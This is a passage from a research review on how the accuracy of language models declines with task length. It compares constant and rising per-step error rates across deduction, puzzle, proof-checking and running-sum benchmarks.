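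The formula matched the measured accuracies well in most cases, but it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short list reversals and failed completely for Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, in which case no single set of faulty parameters could describe its accuracy. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits, pair them up, add each pair and carry. Pro's accuracy then followed the formula.

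This repair supports their explanation, but it also casts doubt on reading q as the number of possible errors. Pro's fitted value was 0.56, which cannot be a count. In binary addition, each digit of the answer can be wrong in only one way, yet the fitted values ranged from 5.2 to 9.5. The model's intermediate steps might add more possible errors, but the fits do not show that q counts them.

Raju and Netrapalli found that v proportional to c fit as well on average as v proportional to c², and that the best fit lay between the two. They preferred c² because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret. The fits therefore do not establish that errors from different tokens add up instead of partly cancelling.

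They also used the theory to design a better prompt. If the noise comes from attention to the wrong tokens, labeling each digit with its place should reduce that noise. They had Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that the hundreds digit, for example, became the coefficient of x². The fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

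Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments on five models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks were replacing letters according to a rule, adding numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. All 19 accuracy curves fell more sharply than a constant-rate exponential, which the researchers could reject in every case. But four other two-parameter formulas, none of them Raju and Netrapalli's, fit about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

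Another experiment by Hou and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the cause. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro split a multiplication of symbol strings into two halves, do each separately and combine the results. The length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136. If the error rate per step were constant, splitting would not help, because the two halves together contain as many steps as the whole. The improvement suggests that each step is more error-prone in a longer task.

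Even a formula that lets the failure rate change with length may not predict results at much greater lengths. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of counting in long texts, fitted such a formula. In 11 of 12 comparisons on shorter texts, a linear change in the failure rate predicted accuracy at held-out lengths better than a logarithmic one. But linear curves fitted on short texts predicted accuracy on long texts with a typical error of 44 percentage points for a Qwen model and 18 for a Gemma model.

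### The "collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, drew wide attention to sudden drops in accuracy. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and analyzed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to near zero. They called this a collapse and attributed it to fundamental limits on reasoning. Near the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had room for more. Giving the models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

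Raju and Netrapalli offer accumulated noise as an alternative explanation. Their version of the puzzle always has ten disks, and the model must list only the first c moves. The prompt includes a rule for working out each move, so the model doesn't have to plan, and the disks have random labels so that a memorized solution won't work. Accuracy still fell as c increased, and it followed their formula. The fitted values imply that accuracy is about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, at 62 moves for Flash and at 115 moves for Pro.

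This shows that a model can fail on long solutions even when it doesn't need to find a strategy. The drop also looks more abrupt when plotted against disks instead of moves. In the experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles but collapsed at nine disks. A constant error rate that gives 18% success over the 255 moves for eight disks would give 3% over the 511 moves for nine, and 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. This collapse therefore doesn't require an error rate that rises with length.

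Shojaee and colleagues also reran the puzzles with R1's temperature set to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed. This is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's theory that the noise is in the model's parameters.

Other results are harder to explain by accumulated noise. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10. If the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one (the prefix assumption), the extra disks should not have made the first error come earlier. In a river-crossing puzzle, the same model made only about four valid moves, which leaves few steps over which noise could accumulate.

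Some of the failures came from the experiment's design. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models sometimes cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short to save space. In a small trial, Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, and several models did well with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came long before a model ran out of space. They also limited their river-crossing analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs of people, where the models still failed.

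Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so output limits cannot fully explain the failures.

### How the two theories look on the straight-line test

The two-rate model gives a straight line on a plot of negative log accuracy against the number of steps, as a constant error rate does, if only key tokens count as steps and the other tokens carry no risk. If every token counts as a step, the line stays straight when key tokens remain a fixed share of the text. It bends downward when the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text's length, and becomes flat if they run out.

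The threshold model gives an S-shaped curve. In the example with a q of 2 and an r of 0.0001, negative log accuracy is 0.02 at c = 50, 0.46 at 100, 1.51 at 200 and 2.80 at 400. A straight line from the origin through the value at 100 would give 0.23, 0.46, 0.92 and 1.83. The curve starts almost flat, steepens until accuracy falls to about 58%, and then becomes less steep. A researcher who measured only accuracies above 60% would see the error rate rise but miss its later decline.

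Noise that grows with the amount of text could therefore explain the plateau and drop in ProLong's results, as could a constant error rate per inference.

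## Experiments that vary the depth of a deduction

The two remaining explanations for ProLong's plateau and drop are noise that grows with the amount of text and a constant error rate per inference. The benchmark's published results can be used to test both, because they include the number of rules and the text length at each depth, as well as a second set of problems in which depth varies but text length does not.

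### ProLong's problems and errors

A typical ProLong rule states that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X and s holds of X. X and Y swap places between p and q, so a model has to track their order. Most rules have about two conditions. One condition leads to a branch of the full remaining depth, while the branches from the others end at random depths. The generator then shuffles all the rules and facts.

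The generator creates each program's unprovable question by copying the facts for a second pair of objects and altering one of the copied facts. Answering the provable question requires every rule, and the median program has 95 rules at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22.

In October 2026, Al-Negheimish and colleagues published scores for models released between February and April of that year. GPT-5.5 maintained high accuracy until depth 16. Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to GPT-5.5 through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. The other six models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 mini and three Qwen models) declined earlier.

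Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave almost no other answer. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. The two Qwen3.5 models more often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

A correct "unprovable" is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed the proof. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 answered 84 of the 100 unprovable questions correctly, but the summaries of its reasoning mentioned the altered fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others, the reason given was that something was unprovable when it was provable, and the remaining 29 gave a vague explanation or none. OpenAI releases only these summaries, so the full reasoning might have mentioned the altered fact more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose reasoning is public, did worse. It answered "unprovable"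 to 97 of the 100 provable questions and 91 of the unprovable ones, and its reasoning mentioned the altered fact in only 11% of those 91.

When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable conclusion, it usually began the chain correctly and then wrote that a necessary fact was missing, although the fact was in the text. This looks more like a failure to find the fact than a failure to apply a rule.

### Error rates per level, per rule and per token

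Al-Negheimish and colleagues give average accuracies up to depth 10 for four open models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. They did not test whether a constant error rate fits these averages, so the calculation below is not theirs. It takes the negative logarithm of chance-corrected accuracy, as in the straight-line test, subtracts the value at depth 0, and divides the difference by the number of levels, rules or tokens the problem adds. If the error rate were constant, every figure in a column would be the same.

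| Depth | Rules | Tokens | Accuracy | Negative log | Rate per level | Rate per rule | Rate per added token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 197 | 99.1% | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 351 | 97.8% | 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 23 | 690 | 89.5% | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 51 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 0.38 | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
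| 10 | 95 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 0.93 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.04% |

Whether the accuracies fit a constant error rate per step depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one level of depth, the error rate rises from 0.7% at depth 4 to 9.1% at depth 10. If a step is one rule, the rate stays between 0.7% and 1.0% from depth 6 onward. The rate per token is about as flat, at 0.03% to 0.04%.

Even the flatter columns are not constant. With an error rate of 0.9% per rule, the models would have scored about 95% at depth 4, but they scored 97.8%, a larger difference than chance would easily produce.

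A constant error rate per rule does reproduce the later collapse. At 1% per rule, accuracy would be about 57% at depth 12 and 52% at depth 14, in line with the near-chance scores of most models beyond depth 10. Accuracy falls so abruptly because the number of rules roughly doubles with every two levels in this range.

GPT-5.5's score of 67% at depth 20, where the median program has 1,820 rules, implies a much lower error rate of about 0.06% per rule, or between 0.04% and 0.09% allowing for chance variation. At 0.06%, it would score 97% at depth 10 and 84% at depth 16. A constant error rate per level that also gave 67% at depth 20 would give 79% at depth 10, which doesn't fit a model whose score stayed high until depth 16.

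Three features of the data make these rates approximate:

- The averages combine a 4-billion-parameter model with one of 1.6 trillion, and a mixture of strong and weak models need not follow the same curve as any one of them.
- The correction for chance assumes that a model which has lost its way still gives an answer. If a model solved 70% of the problems and ran out of tokens on the rest, its corrected score would be 40%, so the token limit may exaggerate the error rate at depth 10.
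- An unprovable question can take less work, because the search can stop at the missing fact. At depth 22, the Prolog interpreter's record of its steps had a median of 16,812 entries for provable questions and 6,184 for unprovable ones.

### Separating depth from the length of the text

The table does not show whether the errors come from the number of rules (depth) or the amount of text (length), because the two rise together. Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a regression to the original results of the same four models, and it attributed nearly all the decline to length and no statistically significant part to depth. But depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, so a regression could hardly separate their effects.

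They therefore built 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each. The text had a median of about 2,600 tokens whatever the depth of the question. The negative logs in this table are again not from their paper.

| Depth | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy | Negative log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.5% | 71% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 67% | 0.41 |
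| 4 | 77.3% | 55% | 0.61 |
| 6 | 76.5% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 74.7% | 49% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 68.3% | 37% | 1.01 |

At depth 0, which requires no deduction, the four models were almost perfect on programs of 133 tokens but only 85.5% accurate on the longer programs. Length alone therefore accounts for about a third of the decline at depth 10, and it lowers accuracy as much as five levels of deduction do.

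From there, the negative log rises roughly linearly, by about 0.07 per level. A constant error rate of 6% to 7% per level therefore fits well when the length is held fixed. Results on the original problems ruled out a constant rate, but each extra level in those problems also added text, which made the later levels look harder than they were.

A constant error rate of 0.7% per rule also fits the results within the margin of error at most depths, if the questions at each depth need about as many rules as the original problems did. The sample is small, since all four models answered the same 100 questions at each depth. An unbranched chain of 20 rules, hidden in a program of the same length, would distinguish the two possibilities, because the models would score 59% at 0.07 per level and 81% at 0.7% per rule.

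A new regression on these results found that depth and length both mattered, and that length had a somewhat larger effect. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary documents. For *Beyond Context Length*, they assembled 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both newer than any in ProLong. Doubling the depth of the reasoning was associated with about the same drop in score as doubling the length of the document. Within the same kind of task, scores were about 1.6 percentage points lower at the 75th percentile of either depth or length than at the 25th.

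That is a small effect compared with ProLong's, and the measure of depth was rough. Qin and colleagues had an AI model reconstruct the reasoning behind each answer and counted the steps on its longest path, including the initial look-up. A second model gave the same depth in only 66% of cases. Errors in these depth labels would tend to make depth look less important than it is.

Qin and colleagues also found that longer documents hurt performance mainly when the relevant passages were widely scattered. Scores stayed relatively stable with length when the passages were close together. ProLong is an extreme case of scattering, since a deep proof needs rules from all over a shuffled program.

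### Finding the next fact

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, examined how much work this search takes. They gave models a list of links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. In a second version, each link became a rule about invented properties, such as "if someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model had to supply only the next step of a proof.

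The distance between start and goal can be a poor measure of such a problem's difficulty. If only one link leaves the starting point, the next step is obvious however far away the goal is. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore measured the lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search a solver needs to identify the correct first step. They varied the lookahead from 2 to 800 and the number of branches at the start from 2 to 16.

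The models included DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with a few tests of o3, so the scores reflect the reasoning models of early 2025. Accuracy at finding paths fell abruptly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. Accuracy on the proof task fell at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, and often leveled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the scores expected from choosing a branch at random. The correction for guessing therefore has to remove a chance score that depends on the number of branches.

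Token limits did not cause the drops. The reasoning models rarely reached them and tended to write less as the lookahead increased.

The most informative test used single chains with no branches, up to 1,536 links long. The models did better on these than on branched problems, but their accuracy still dropped quickly at large depths. But when Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the links in path order instead of shuffling them, all the models were nearly perfect. Reordering the links changes neither the number of steps nor the amount of text, so neither quantity can explain the failures by itself, and much of the difficulty must lie in finding the next link.

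DeepSeek R1's written reasoning supports this. Rameshkumar and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which it wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15, it had overlooked a listed link, much as GPT-5.5 overlooked facts in ProLong. R1 then usually continued correctly along the wrong branch, so a single early omission led to the wrong answer.

If the chance of overlooking a link grows with the length of the list, accuracy will fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. Suppose that this chance is proportional to the number of links and that a model correctly follows 95% of 100-link chains. Doubling the chain doubles both the number of searches and the risk in each one, so the negative log of accuracy quadruples. The model would succeed on 81% of 200-link chains, 44% of 400-link chains and 4% of 800-link chains. With a constant error rate per link, it would succeed on 66% of 800-link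 chains.

Error rates also rise quickly on much shorter chains. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With 144 variables, an updated version of DeepSeek R1 was wrong 0.04% of the time when the shortest chain connecting the two had three links and 0.78% of the time when it had seven. If the error rate per link were constant, the model would have been wrong only about 0.09% of the time at seven links.

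Extra text is unlikely to be the cause here, because long chains are most common when the list contains few equalities. But a solver must also explore routes that lead nowhere, and longer chains have more of them. Each link in the shortest chain may therefore require several look-ups, as a level of depth does in ProLong.

Zheng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Its error rate was 4% for one link, 58% for two and about 85% for three. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the model must have been answering "not equal" by default, which resembles the bias toward "unprovable" in ProLong. With extended reasoning, its error rate never exceeded about 1% in problems with 144 variables.

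A long list of statements does not always require a long deduction. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described people standing in a line through statements about neighbors, then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In results from October 2026, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort answered 99.9% of the original questions correctly over lines of 4 to 1,024 people. But one look-up is enough to answer such a question. If Amy is known to be at one end and any statement puts her in front of someone, she must be at the front. The result therefore does not establish that the model can carry out 1,023 inferences, and it need not contradict ProLong.

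### Constant-rate fits on other tasks

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted a constant error rate directly. They varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 in three tasks and ran each model 40 times at each length. The five models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, were already old when the results appeared in June 2026. The table compares Claude's measured accuracy with the fitted curve for each task.

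| Task | Fitted error rate per step | 5 steps: measured (fitted) | 10 steps: measured (fitted) | 50 steps: measured (fitted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updating seven variables | 1.3% | 98% (94%) | 90% (88%) | 55% (52%) |
| Transforming a 3 × 3 grid | 7.1% | 58% (69%) | 25% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
| Tracking alliances among ten agents | 13.7% | 35% (48%) | 5% (23%) | 5% (below 0.1%) |

A constant rate fits the first task well. On the other two tasks, accuracy was below the curve at every length up to 20 steps and mostly above it from 25 steps onward. Chapra and colleagues report that the model explains more than 90% of the variation on both the variable and grid tasks, but it fits Claude's results on the grid task badly.

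Some of the late successes were probably luck. On the alliance task, 56% of Claude's correct answers followed an error in the working. This task's high error rate per step is also partly due to its larger steps, since every new alliance or rivalry can change the relationships among many other agents.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of problems with several valid proofs, found that success declined steadily with depth, unlike studies that found a sudden drop. The decline was less steep for reasoning models.

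The error-rate approach also assumes that the model carries out the steps one after another. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on deductions up to depth 6, with and without written working. Networks with enough layers did almost as well without written working as with it, but they still needed it for depths greater than those in their training. A model that answers immediately can use only a fixed number of layers to reach its answer, so its failures on deep problems may reflect that limit instead of accumulated errors.

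### Filling in a proof and checking one

Yes/no questions don't show how much of a proof a model got right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoided this problem by using proofs that a computer can check line by line. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a small proof language whose full definition fits in a prompt. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onward.

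One task replaced between 30% and 90% of the formulas and rule names in a proof with blanks. The model had to fill every blank so that the whole proof worked. Any valid completion counted, even if it differed from the original. The 300 proofs had a median of 25 lines, and accuracy generally fell as proofs got longer. For most of the weaker models, accuracy was close to zero by 30 to 35 lines. It declined gently for the best four models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was almost flat.

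In another task, models had to judge whether a complete proof was correct and, if not, locate the first error. Length made much less difference here. The best models stayed above 80% on proofs of up to about 50 lines, and most weaker models declined only modestly.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the contrast to different error rates. Both tasks require a long run of correct decisions, but recognizing a valid line is easier than producing one. If a model misjudges 0.1% of the lines it checks, it will check 60 lines without a mistake 94% of the time. If it fills 1% of blanks incorrectly, it will complete 60 of them without a mistake only 55% of the time. A flawed proof requires fewer correct decisions, because the model can stop at the first error. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show how accuracy can appear not to decline over a short range when the error rate per step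 is constant.

If this explanation is right, checking should also fail once the proofs are long enough, and it does. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four leading models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines to check, of which 41 were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%. Always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. At the illustrative error rate of 0.1% per line, a model would check a correct proof of average length (839 lines) without a false alarm only 43% of the time. The long proofs were also more intricate, with assumptions nested inside other assumptions, so length may not be the only cause.

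Rameshkumar and colleagues found a sharper decline with length when reasoning models looked for errors in mathematical proofs written by people. However, those proofs were noisy, and the models also reported errors in some that nobody had altered.

The blank-filling task also has a long version, with 50 proofs of median length 400 lines. Three models have scores on both versions, which allows a rough test of the constant-rate model. The median long proof is 16 times as long as the median short one, so if the error rate per line were constant, accuracy on the long proofs would equal accuracy on the short proofs raised to the 16th power. The predictions below are not from the paper.

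| Model | Short proofs | Predicted for long proofs | Measured on long proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 19% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 15% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 72% | 34% |

The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude are compatible with a constant rate, given a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points on the long proofs. Gemini did much worse than predicted, even though the long proofs gave more help with each line. Fewer than 1% of the inference steps in the long proofs were completely blank, compared with 16% in the short ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the difficulty to keeping hundreds of lines consistent with one another. The time limit may also have contributed, because a run counted as a failure if it produced no answer within 30 minutes.

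## Experiments that score each step of a long task

A wrong final answer shows that a model made a mistake but not where. Accuracy might fall quickly as tasks get longer because errors become more common as a run goes on, or because every step of a long problem is harder from the start. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by scoring each step.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose steps are easy even for small models. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any mistake comes from carrying out the plan.

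The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on 100 sequences each and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn.

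When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, the models remained nearly perfect over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when the models had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore came from updating the total while doing something else.

The researchers also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. It differs from 1 − ε because ε covers only steps with no earlier mistake. If a model became more error-prone after its first mistake, its average turn accuracy would fall even if ε were constant.

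### Errors planted in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Planting errors in the history reduced accuracy further, and more errors reduced it more. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Training teaches a language model to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

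Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks, but they were not better at handling planted errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Self-conditioning can begin only after a mistake, so the results with a correct history are the ones relevant to ε. They suggest that ε rose with length in the smaller models and stayed low for at least 100 turns in the largest, though a small rise could go undetected when scores are near perfect. Self-conditioning matters more when an agent can repair its mistakes, because one mistake raises the chance of another before the agent has recovered.

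*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect in question answering. Wrong answers earlier in the conversation reduced models' performance by 10% to 62%, and adding more made the models more susceptible. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random from multiple-choice options, so models repeated even mistakes they would have been unlikely to make on their own.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the running-sum task. When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every previous answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to answer correctly rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each turn more independently.

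Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning.
- Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.
- Deleting older turns helped considerably, but a running sum needs only the latest total. Many tasks depend on older information.

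An agent's mistakes can also remain in its environment even after they are removed from its history. If an agent corrupts a file, deleting the record of the action doesn't restore the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiments planted errors in a history with no corresponding environment, so they could not separate the effect of the record from that of the damage.

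Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its earlier behavior or may have failed to find a better one.

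### Step counts for reasoning models

To test stronger models, Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and asked for the sum in a single turn. They searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time, so their counts are 80% horizons and are not directly comparable with 50% horizons. The last two columns of this table, which are not from the paper, show what the counts would imply if the error rate were constant.

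| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step | Implied 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% | about 6,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% | about 1,300 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% | about 1,200 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | about 370 steps |

Each step in this task is one lookup and one addition, and DeepSeek R1 completed more than 100 of them. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six values, so much of the difference between models comes from how well they use written reasoning.

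The counts are approximate because the researchers tested each of these models on only 20 to 50 sequences. With 20 sequences and a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of nine percentage points. The 50% horizons are probably too high, because error rates rose with length in other experiments.

A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrices, whose products are much harder to compute in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply many more with it.

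There appear to be no published running-sum scores for models released after 2025. The nearest evidence comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event leads to the next. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Each of these steps involves far more work than a lookup and an addition, so the results do not show how many running-sum steps the newer models could complete.

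### Errors in different parts of a step

A single step can require several skills, which can deteriorate at different rates. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on a ledger of 400 records processed one at a time. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two integers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of giving the sum.

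Serval scored these parts separately in 20 runs on each of two machines. The measure was the error rate for a part before its first error, which corresponds to ε for a task that consists only of that part. On the first machine, the results were:

- The counter was right at all 8,000 steps.
- The error rate for copying the code and adding the integers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step.
- The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second half.

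If any mistake ruined the task, the overall rate would rise from about 0.6% to 1.5% per step, and almost all of the increase would come from one skill.

The task's design caused part of this increase. The most distant repeats, of codes from 300 steps earlier, could occur only in the last 100 steps. For repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so these did not get harder to recognize. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterward.

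The instruction was the same at every step, but the number of codes to remember kept growing. The same can happen in software work if a later decision must be consistent with everything the agent has already written. Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the duplicate-recognition error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps before the first mistake of any kind. But that comparison included just five late errors on each machine.

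The counter was reliable only while the text around it stayed simple. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. The inserted text affected copying and adding much less, and may not have affected them at all.

Serval also tested what happens after a mistake by adding ten to one of the model's counter values in its history and letting the run continue. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When an exact reminder of the correct count came before each later record, all 20 returned to the right number within two steps.

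A single reminder was less dependable. In runs with irrelevant text, Serval gave the correct count once, after the first counter error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 then stayed correct to the end and 5 never recovered. So the same mistake can ruin a run or do no harm, depending on how often correct information returns. An agent may get such reminders by rereading a file or rerunning a test, but a model working only from its own earlier answers does not.

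Larger models made fewer late errors. After step 173, the error rate for recognizing duplicates was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and about 0.05% for the 32-billion one.

### The same steps in a longer task

These experiments compare early and late steps, which may differ in difficulty. Using the same steps in tasks of different lengths gives a cleaner comparison and tests the prefix assumption directly.

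*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests this with chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a number. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in another. For example, if the current number is 3 and the entries are 2 and 1, the result is 7. Every result is a single digit, so the numbers do not grow. The model must report every result, which shows where it makes its first mistake.

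In the pilot, Zhao made a 24-step version and a 48-step version of each of 100 chains, with the same first 24 steps in both. Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. These rates are equivalent to average error rates of 0.6% and 1.4% per step. The success rate on the first 24 steps was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

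Further experiments with new chains gave differences of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhao also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using longer tasks because it made too few mistakes on the short ones. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task.

The extra errors were spread unevenly across the shared steps. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, task length made no difference over the first six steps, and the gap was only two percentage points by step 18. Among runs still correct at step 18, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

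A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more results. To separate these effects, Zhao supplied lists of 48 entries but asked for only the first 24 results. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so another condition added the same sentence to the version with 24 entries. The equivalent conditions for gpt-oss-20b used 48 and 96 entries. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced success on the shared steps.

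| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lengthening the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the results, without the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, longer lists account for more than the total loss, because the added sentence seems to have offset a little of it. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists account for about half. In the 96-step task, 69 of 800 runs had no readable answer, which may explain some of the remaining loss. Even if all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, the total loss would still have been at least 22.8 percentage points.

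The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than studies of long contexts usually examine. They also led the model to write 42% more, so the errors may come from its longer output rather than the longer prompt.

Another possible cause is losing track of the position in the lists. Zhao found that 68% of the first wrong results could have come from using an entry one or two places away. But many such matches occur by chance because every result is a single digit. Using an entry five or six places away would have given the same wrong result in 38% of cases.

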